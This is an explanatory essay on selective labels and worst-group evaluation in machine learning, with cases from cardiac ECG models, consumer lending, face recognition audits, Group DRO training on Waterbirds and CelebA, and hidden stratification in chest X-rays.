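An estimate for the new county can be made by weighting each released defendant from the original county by (how common such defendants are in the new county ÷ how common they are in the original county) × (1 ÷ their chance of release in the original county).

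If a certain kind of defendant is twice as common in the new county, and judges in the original county released half of these defendants, each of their known outcomes counts four times. In experiments with health records, this weighting estimated a model's error in the new population better than methods that corrected only for the difference between populations or only for the missing outcomes.

The estimate depends on four assumptions. Released and detained people with the same record must behave alike, and so must people with the same record in both counties. Every kind of defendant must have had some chance of release in the original county, and no kind can be vastly more common in the new one. The available data do not allow a direct test of either assumption about behaviour, so even a precise estimate may be badly wrong.

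### Heart attacks among patients nobody tested

Medicine has a similar problem when a diagnosis requires an invasive test. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. The diagnosis is confirmed by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, so the label exists only for patients doctors chose to test.

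Some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually order the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result.

| ECG | Patients tested | Tested patients who are ill | Patients not tested | Untested patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 40 (50%) | 920 | 10 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

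A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk. This is correct for those patients, but among the untested patients a normal ECG means lower risk.

Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in emergency department data from an American hospital. They trained three models on patients who had been catheterized, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For untested patients, they checked whether the scores predicted a major cardiac event or death within 30 days. They also trained models on specific diagnoses at a Chinese hospital, where every patient in the dataset had received the invasive test, and applied those models to the American patients.

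| What the model learned to predict | AUC, tested patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass surgery (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attack (three models, each for a different type or definition) | 0.626–0.638 | 0.680–0.709 |
| Unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that chose a model by its score on tested patients would have picked one that ranked untested patients worse than chance. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those the angina model scored in the lowest tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

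The outcomes for tested and untested patients differ, which may explain part of the drop in the first row, but it can't explain why the heart attack models still worked on the same untested patients. In a simulation, reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, because the doctors' reasons for testing were not in the ECG. Reweighting by the true probabilities of testing, which depended on those reasons, did prevent it.

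A cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis, since some missed patients recover and some patients have an event for another reason. But the hospital can follow the patients it did not test, while a court has no comparable way to learn which of the people it detained would have returned to court if released.

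## Consumer lending: rejected applicants who never enter the data

A lender has to lend to someone to find out whether they would repay, just as a court has to release a defendant to find out whether they would return. Lenders also retrain their scoring models on the results of past loans. If an early model rejects everyone in some group, the lender has no repayment data for that group. The next model is then trained without new evidence about these people and rejects them again.

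### How a wrong estimate survives retraining

Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply to a lender each year, and 85% of them would repay. The lender has made only five loans to such people, and three of the borrowers repaid, so its model estimates a repayment rate of 60%. The lender requires at least 75%, so it refuses all 1,000. A year later it retrains the model on the same five loans, gets 60% again and refuses the next 1,000.

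A little bad luck can start this loop. When 85% of a group would repay, five loans produce three or fewer repayments about 16% of the time. If instead only 60% of a group would repay but the first five borrowers all did, the lender would make more loans, see the defaults and stop. Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too high, but an estimate that falls below the threshold stays there.

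The lender's accounts also record only one kind of mistake. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $300, so the lender breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. Each default appears in the accounts as a $300 loss with a borrower's name and a date, but no entry records the $100 in profit lost by refusing someone who would have repaid. If the lender refuses a group of 1,000 applicants a year, 850 of whom would have repaid, it gives up an unrecorded 850 × $100 − 150 × $300 = $40,000 a year.

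Now suppose the lender accepts a random 2% of the group. It makes 20 loans, of which about 17 are repaid and three default. Including the original five loans, 20 of 25 have been repaid, or 80%, so the lender starts accepting the group. The cost of this trial depends on whether the model was right.

| True repayment rate | Repaid | Defaults | Result of 20 random loans | Result of lending to all 1,000 |
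|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17 | 3 | $800 gain | $40,000 gain |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | $1,200 loss | $60,000 loss |

The lender accepts an expected loss of $1,200 to find out whether it is missing $40,000 a year. Twenty loans don't settle the question, since 17 repayments are consistent with a true repayment rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The new estimate also has about a one in six chance of still being below 75%, in which case the lender would have to continue the trial for another year.

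### Censoring

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this problem censoring, adapting a statistical term for missing outcomes. In the paper's framework, a lender repeatedly fits a model to its data, accepts applicants who score above a threshold, and adds their outcomes to the data. The system censors people with a given set of characteristics if, from some point on, every new model rejects them.

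Rejected applicants might really have defaulted, so censoring their outcomes is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem when the lender assumes they would have defaulted and never checks. The risk is greatest when the original data were sparse or unreliable, or when the link between applicants' characteristics and repayment changes over time.

Chien and colleagues describe four ways a group's exclusion can start. The original data may leave out the group's good borrowers, as happened when American lenders refused people in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Records may also be less reliable for some groups. In one of their examples, 70 of 100 people have the good outcome, but 40% of those outcomes are recorded wrongly, so only 42 appear good and the model rejects the whole group. A lender may also raise its threshold during a recession and exclude a group that later models never readmit.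 Finally, applicants or the available data may change, for example if a lender stops collecting home ownership data but its model still uses it.

A refusal also denies the applicant a chance to build the credit history that the next lender will ask for. Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million US consumers are in this position.

The simulation used eight artificial populations. A group making up 15% of applicants started with no good outcomes in the training data. In each of 12 periods, the lender received 100 new applications, plus repeat applications from people it had refused, and retrained its model. The table gives averages over ten runs for a population in which every characteristic in the model affects repayment. AUC is again the chance that the model ranks a random good case above a random bad one.

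| Lender's policy | AUC on the lender's own data | AUC for all applicants | Approval rate for the excluded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0.0% |
| Also accept 1% of refused applicants at random | 0.783 | 0.738 | 14.6% |
| Recourse (advice on how to qualify) | 0.767 | 0.727 | 41.6% |
| Recourse and random acceptance | 0.767 | 0.738 | 53.0% |
| No exclusion to begin with | 0.779 | 0.777 | 58.6% |

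A lender that compared these policies using its own data would choose the one with no safeguard, which has the highest AUC in the first column and the lowest in the second. That policy looks best because the lender never tests its model on the people it refuses.

Random acceptance can be slow to help a small group. If the group makes up 1% of refused applicants and a lender accepts one refused applicant at random each period, the group will wait 100 periods on average for its first loan. A bank with 100,000 refusals a period could accept 1% of them at random and expect to make ten loans to the group in the first period. Chien and colleagues also tested a version that favours applicants with the lowest scores, which raised the excluded group's approval rate from 14.6% to 21.3% because the initial model had given that group very low scores.

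### Recourse

Recourse means telling a refused applicant what to change in order to qualify. The software searches for the easiest change that would move the applicant above the threshold, such as saving another $500. It excludes changes that are impossible or unrealistic, such as becoming younger. If the applicant makes the change and reapplies, the lender makes the loan and records the outcome.

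The advice works best when the change makes repayment more likely. Extra savings may help someone through a bad month, but closing an unused account may raise a score without affecting the person's finances. In the simulation above, Chien and colleagues measured a 21.7% net improvement in applicants' true prospects from following the advice. In a population where the advice affected only the score, the improvement was 3.2%, and random acceptance produced a more accurate model than recourse (AUC of 0.763 versus 0.707).

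These simulations optimistically assume that every refused applicant follows the advice and reapplies. A lender that hasn't guaranteed acceptance may retrain its model in the meantime and refuse them again. Some people also have no feasible way to qualify. Recourse also gives the lender data on people only after they have changed, so it may never learn whether they would have repaid without changing. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* recommends combining recourse with random acceptance when the lender doesn't know which characteristics affect repayment, provided both are ethical in that setting.

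### Fairness and stability measured on accepted applicants

Selective labels can also hide unfairness between groups. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to accept the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, and the lender accepts 90 of them from one group and 50 from the other, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the lender looks only at people it accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that for this standard the gap among accepted applicants is zero whatever the true gap is.

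The researchers then simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A score rises by one when a borrower repays, falls by one after a default and stays the same after a refusal. Three existing algorithms designed to limit unfairness measured it only on accepted applicants and left true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 for an algorithm that only maximised profit. The researchers' own method predicts the missing outcomes and discourages the lender from refusing people very different from those it has accepted, since predictions about such people are unreliable. It reduced the gap to three points.

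This reduced the lender's total from 1,625 to 1,246 units. Both figures seem to include the 1,000 units it started with, so its gain fell by about 60%. The simulation assigns a high cost to defaults, and a real lender's costs could be quite different.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained and also changes the population it scores, for example by affecting people's credit. Under certain conditions, retraining normally settles on a stable model that remains the best fit for the population it creates. The researchers prove that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a very different model, even if the model doesn't change the population.

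In a lending version of the simple case used in the proof, 900 renters and 100 homeowners apply for loans, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, which can be zero or positive. A positive weight raises the homeowners' estimated chance of repaying above 50% and lowers the renters' below it, and the lender accepts anyone at 50% or more. If the weight starts positive, the lender accepts only homeowners. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises the weight as far as it can go, and the renters' estimates fall further. Retraining on all 1,000 applicants' outcomes would set the weight to zero, and the lender would accept everyone. The example depends on a very rigid model, but it shows that a lender can become more confident about refusing people without any new evidence about them.

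The proposed remedy is to train against the worst plausible outcomes for refused applicants. Suppose borrowers with a score of 650 repay 80% of the time, and the lender assumes that the repayment rate changes by at most two percentage points for every ten points of score. At a score of 600, the rate must then be between 70% and 90%. In a simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer to the model the lender would have reached with complete data than any alternative did. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. But a lender with a fixed threshold can't determine from accepted applicants alone how quickly the repayment rate changes with score. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

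### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to avoid the expense of lending at random by estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) explains that it includes several ways of filling in the missing outcomes, such as reweighting and extrapolating from accepted applicants. A lender can also count every refused applicant as a default.

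This can repeat the original mistake, as the example of the 1,000 applicants shows. One method labels refused applicants as repaid or defaulted by comparing their scores with a cutoff. The whole group has an estimated repayment rate of 60%, below the 75% cutoff, so the lender records 1,000 defaults that never happened. Adding them lowers the estimated rate from three in five to three in 1,005.

A more careful lender might assign outcomes in proportion to the model's estimate, recording 600 repayments and 400 defaults. The estimate stays at 60%, but it now appears to rest on 1,005 cases instead of five. The invented outcomes would also reduce the effect of any real evidence that arrived later. If the lender then made 20 random loans and 17 borrowers repaid, the estimate would rise only to 60.5%, compared with 80% without the invented outcomes.

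Another method, parcelling, lets an analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. It works if the analyst adjusts for the right amount of extra risk, but the lender can't check that amount because it has no outcomes for the refused applicants.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reported that an improved method outperformed earlier ones on real credit data. The method labels some of the refused applicants, retrains the model and repeats the process. A later version also leaves out the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because the model's predictions about them are least reliable. Leaving them out reduces the risk of compounding errors, but it also makes the method least useful for these applicants, about whom the lender knows the least.

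Outcomes from other lenders are better evidence than guesses about how refused applicants would have repaid. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) followed the credit reports of mortgage applicants, including those whom lenders refused. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their report, so repayment of other debts could indicate how risky a refused applicant was. This doesn't work for someone whom every lender has refused, and repaying a credit card is only a rough guide to repaying a mortgage.

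### A lender that accepted applicants at random

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied loans that a real lender had approved at random, a kind of data few researchers have seen. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans to customers in Spain, approved 1,967 applications this way, including some it would normally have refused. The researchers called a loan bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months.

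| Applications | Number | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the usual way | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Accepted at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The random loans went bad 1.7 times as often as the ordinary ones, so Monedo's model was useful. Monedo would also have greatly overestimated how well a model performed on all applicants if it had judged the model by its results on accepted ones.

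The three rows can't all describe the same mix of applicants. Monedo accepted 69% of the applications in the first two rows, so even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been only 58%, compared with 66% in the random sample. The random loans may date from a different period, or the data may contain too many accepted applications. Kozodoi and colleagues mention acceptance rates of 20% to 40% as typical of Monedo's past policy. At those rates, the figures would imply that roughly 16% to 27% of refused applicants would have repaid. That is a substantial number of people, but it doesn't show whether lending to refused applicants as a group would have been profitable, or whether the model was especially wrong about some of them.

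About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans in the sample went bad, about 530 more than if Monedo had made the same number of ordinary loans. But the sample let the researchers test reject inference on a group meant to represent everyone who applied, and they found only modest benefits. Testing on accepted applicants alone had given misleading results.

They had more success with a method for evaluating models. It assigns each refused applicant a random outcome, using the chance of default implied by an earlier score, then calculates the model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. They estimate that using this method to choose acceptance rates could raise profit by about 8%. The method still relies on the earlier score, so it could miss a group that the score had always misjudged.

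### Objections to random acceptance

Accepting applicants at random can be expensive, as Monedo's losses show. The lender can limit the cost by accepting fewer people at random, offering smaller loans, or restricting the trial to applicants near the threshold. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a version of their fairness method that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance under the lender's policy. The gap between groups was still only five points, and the lender earned more than under the full version. But a restricted trial will never include a group that the model has placed far below the threshold.

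The harm to borrowers is harder to answer. An applicant may reasonably take an offer as a sign that the lender thinks they can repay, and a default can damage their credit for years. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores helped the excluded group in the simulation, but it puts most of this risk on the people predicted to be least likely to repay. A lender could check affordability separately, tell applicants that the loan is part of a trial and agree not to report defaults to credit bureaus. These precautions would reduce the harm but might change who accepts the offer and how they behave, which would make the results less representative.

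An ordinary lottery gives every refused applicant the same chance of a loan, which is arguably fairer than refusing them all based on five old loans. Some people object that it treats identical applicants differently. Chien and colleagues think people may accept this in lending, but they warn that in criminal justice it may violate the constitutional right to equal treatment.

Lenders may also have to explain their refusals, and Chien and colleagues argue that chance makes a decision harder to justify to someone who lost out. A lender could reply that it still refused the applicant because of a low score, and that the lottery only made exceptions for others. Whether a regulator would accept that depends on the local rules. Regulators also have a reason to want the data. Coston and colleagues note that financial regulators investigate whether a lender could have made more loans to minority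 applicants without affecting its default rate, and a lender that has never lent to such applicants has no repayment records of its own to answer that question.

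## Image classifiers scored by their worst group

An image classifier (software that sorts pictures into categories) is easier to evaluate than a lending system because people can look at every test picture and record the right answer. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The classifier's owner can calculate accuracy for each group of pictures as well as overall, and worst-group accuracy can be far below the average.

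### The 2018 audit of face classifiers

The best-known measurement of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three products that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, as they stood in April and May 2017. In two existing collections of test faces, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

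| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each product's errors. The sample included about 270 of these women, so sampling error is at most six points either way and can't explain the gap. Poor photographs don't seem to explain it either. In the South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker women and no one from any other group.

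The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. In one of the older collections, 59.4% of the people were lighter men and only 4.4% were darker women. If Microsoft's product had kept its error rate for each group on that collection, its overall error rate would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

### Later government tests

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. A recognition algorithm calculates a similarity score for two photographs, and the user sets a threshold above which the two count as the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), complain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people had widely cited studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition. They tested 189 recognition algorithms on 18 million photographs.

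NIST found that false positives, in which a face recognition algorithm matches two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some groups as in others. False negatives, in which it fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three. But some developers' search algorithms had no detectable group differences in false positives, and one of those algorithms was among the most accurate NIST had tested.

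NIST now publishes worst-group figures for each algorithm that compares pairs of photographs. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST first sets the algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then reports the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio of those two rates.

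The UK Home Office commissioned a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database, and how often it returned someone when the person was not in it.

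| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, white men | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

A false positive can make someone in the database a suspect, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the submitted picture.

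The UK government published a *Summary* (2025) with the results. It says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. It also says the software is more likely to incorrectly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances", but gives no threshold and no error rate for any group. In the table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reached 99%, and at those thresholds the software returned somebody in at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database.

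Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. That was a real loss for investigators, but the figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

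Officers check every possible match by eye. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the old software's maker says later versions had already greatly reduced the bias.

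### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier can also fail on a group because some irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, appear over water, and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. A model that used only the background would be 95% accurate on these pictures, but it would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

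They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a model to distinguish blond hair from dark. Few of the men are blond, so a person's sex helps predict the label. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, or 0.9%.

In both cases the researchers started with ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures, and trained it further in the ordinary way. On new Waterbirds pictures it was 97.3% accurate overall but only 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA it was 94.8% accurate overall but only 41.1% accurate on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

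### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss on a picture is a number that is higher the less probability the model gives to the right answer. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over θ the maximum over *g* of E[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) | group *g*].

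Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, ℓ for the loss, and E for the expected value within group *g*. The training data must record each picture's group, but the finished model doesn't need that information.

The largest group loss is also the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups could produce. If an owner expects the mixture to change, for instance because a bird classifier will move from the coast to a forest, they know the average loss won't exceed that figure as long as the pictures within each group stay similar.

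Group DRO works as follows.

1. Give every group a weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. Measure the model's loss on training pictures from the groups.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model to reduce its loss, with each group's pictures counting in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

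Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.5. The multipliers are e^0.1 = 1.11 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. The second group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher. Sagawa and colleagues found that adjusting weights gradually was more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step. Training with gradual adjustment takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

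### Strong regularisation

At first Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA. The network had enough parameters to fit almost every training picture, including those in the rare groups, so the errors appeared only on new pictures. Even the highest group training loss was close to zero, which left Group DRO with nothing to correct.

Regularisation is a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common kind adds λ times the sum of the model's squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

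| Training method | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual λ | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual λ | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, high λ | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, high λ | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, high λ, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

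With a high λ, the network could no longer fit every training picture, so the training method determined which errors remained. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group was 35.7% with ordinary training, even on the training pictures, compared with 97.5% with Group DRO.

On CelebA, an owner who chose among these five models by average accuracy would pick ordinary training with a high λ, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the five.

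The adjustment in the last row adds *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training pictures in the group and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. It is meant to correct for models fitting small groups too closely. With Group DRO and a high λ, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest.

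Stopping training after a single pass through the images also regularised the model. With this early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.3% on the worst CelebA group, with averages of 93.2% and 91.8%.

These gains come with more errors overall. On 10,000 new pictures with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, ordinary training with the usual λ would make 270 errors and the adjusted version of Group DRO 630. Only about 117 of those pictures would show a waterbird on land. If that was the worst group, improving its accuracy from 60.0% to 90.5% would avoid about 36 errors but add nearly 400 in the other groups. Group DRO without the adjustment is a better compromise, with only about 70 more errors overall than ordinary training. Either version makes sense if errors in the rare group do much more harm than others, or if that group may become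 more common. If neither applies, the ordinary model is probably the better choice.

### Simple reweighting

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often during training. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with Group DRO, trying more training settings than before. They added a third task, MultiNLI, in which the language model BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that data, words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction, and a model may rely on them too much.

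| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's gain for the worst group. On CelebA it fell 5.6 points short of Group DRO, but that gap is about one and a half times its standard error and could be chance. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO gained 11 points. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and equal sampling seems to have put too much weight on the rarest one.

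Better fixed weights may not solve this. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights gives the same model as minimising the worst case. Neural networks don't have convex losses. In a counterexample with two data points, one model has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

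ResNet50 and BERT are small by current standards, so these results don't show whether a larger pretrained model would need either method. Grother and colleagues expected more accurate face recognition algorithms to have smaller group differences because they make fewer errors. An owner can find out by training its own model all three ways and comparing the results for each group.

### Statistical error in small groups

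If a classifier is right about a share *p* of *n* test cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a measured accuracy of 80% on 50 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Several pictures of the same person give less evidence about a group's error rate than the same number of pictures of different people. The UK test included 60 Black women and searched for each of them roughly ten times in a database that didn't include her. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false positive rate would have been about 1.2 points. The National Physical Laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the 0.04% it measured for white people.

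Choosing the lowest of many scores adds a further error. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups, and the owner tests it on 50 cases from each. The worst group will score about 69% on average, and there is a 71% chance that at least one group will score 70% or less. The owner might then spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist. Small samples can also hide a real failure. If a group's true accuracy is 60%, it will still score 80% or better on a test of ten cases about one time in six.

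An owner can set a minimum group size, such as 250 cases for a margin of error of five percentage points at 80% accuracy. The owner should collect more cases from groups below the minimum, because leaving them out of the report hides the groups the classifier is most likely to fail on. In their Waterbirds test pictures, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water. When they calculated average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

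An owner who cannot get more cases can pool information across groups by moving each group's measured accuracy towards the overall average. One way is to add imaginary cases with average accuracy to each group, for example 100 of them. If the average is 80%, a group that scores 66% on 50 cases gets an estimate of 75%, while a group that scores 66% on 1,000 cases gets 67%. The right number of imaginary cases depends on how much the groups' true accuracies differ. Pooling prevents many false alarms, but it makes a real failure in a small group look milder.

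The most reliable check is to test the model again on fresh data. In the example with 20 equal groups, the group that scored 69% would score about 80% on average in a second test. An owner who used worst-group accuracy to choose among many models also needs fresh data, because part of the winning model's score will be luck.

A stricter threshold for significance also helps when there are many comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory made 12 main comparisons between groups and called a difference significant if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone) was below 0.05. It considered a correction for multiple tests unnecessary. Dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a cautious limit of about 0.004. Under that limit, the differences in false positives between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the differences by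 sex (p = 0.025) and age (p = 0.005) would not. The difference by sex is probably real anyway, since NIST had found more false positives among women across many algorithms and millions of photographs.

### The choice of groups

The worst-group figure also depends on how the owner divides the cases. In the 2018 audit, Microsoft's classifier had a worst-group error rate of 10.7% when cases were divided by sex (for women), 12.9% by skin type (for darker people) and 20.8% by both. Dividing by skin type alone would have been misleading for Face++, which misclassified 16.5% of darker people. Almost all of those errors were on women, and darker men were the group it classified best.

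Worst-group accuracy depends on how the cases are grouped, so an owner can raise it by choosing broad groups and a critic can lower it by dividing them further. If every case is its own group, any classifier that makes a single mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The owner can limit this manipulation by choosing the groups before testing, based on who might be harmed and which irrelevant features might predict the label, and by publishing the number of cases in each group.

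A group with a high error rate can suffer fewer errors than a larger group with a lower rate. When the National Physical Laboratory gave each combination of sex and ethnicity equal weight among the submitted pictures and set the threshold at 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When it weighted the pictures to match police arrest figures, which include far more men, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men became the largest group, at 29%. The owner needs error rates to judge whether the software treats people equally and error counts to judge where the most harm occurs.

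Group labels can be imperfect and still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with a label for lipstick in place of the one for male. They also added four distracting labels, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups when combined with lipstick and hair colour. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. The lipstick label helped because it is closely related to sex in these photographs. If none of an owner's labels is related to the failing group, worst-group accuracy won't reveal the failure.

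## Medical imaging: failures in groups nobody had labelled

An owner can calculate worst-group accuracy, or train for it with Group DRO, only if somebody has recorded which group each case belongs to. Medical images often lack that information. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and near its edge, and a model may miss one kind without anyone being able to count the misses. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; published version 2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" for this problem, in which the data contain unidentified subsets and the model's performance differs between them.

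### The chest drain

One striking example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

They tested a neural network that reproduced a 2017 design. It had learned from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, to detect 14 conditions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

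| X-rays | AUC for pneumothorax | Share of the model's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | Not reported |

In the test data, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was much worse at finding the untreated cases, which are the ones a hospital would want software to find.

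### Recent models

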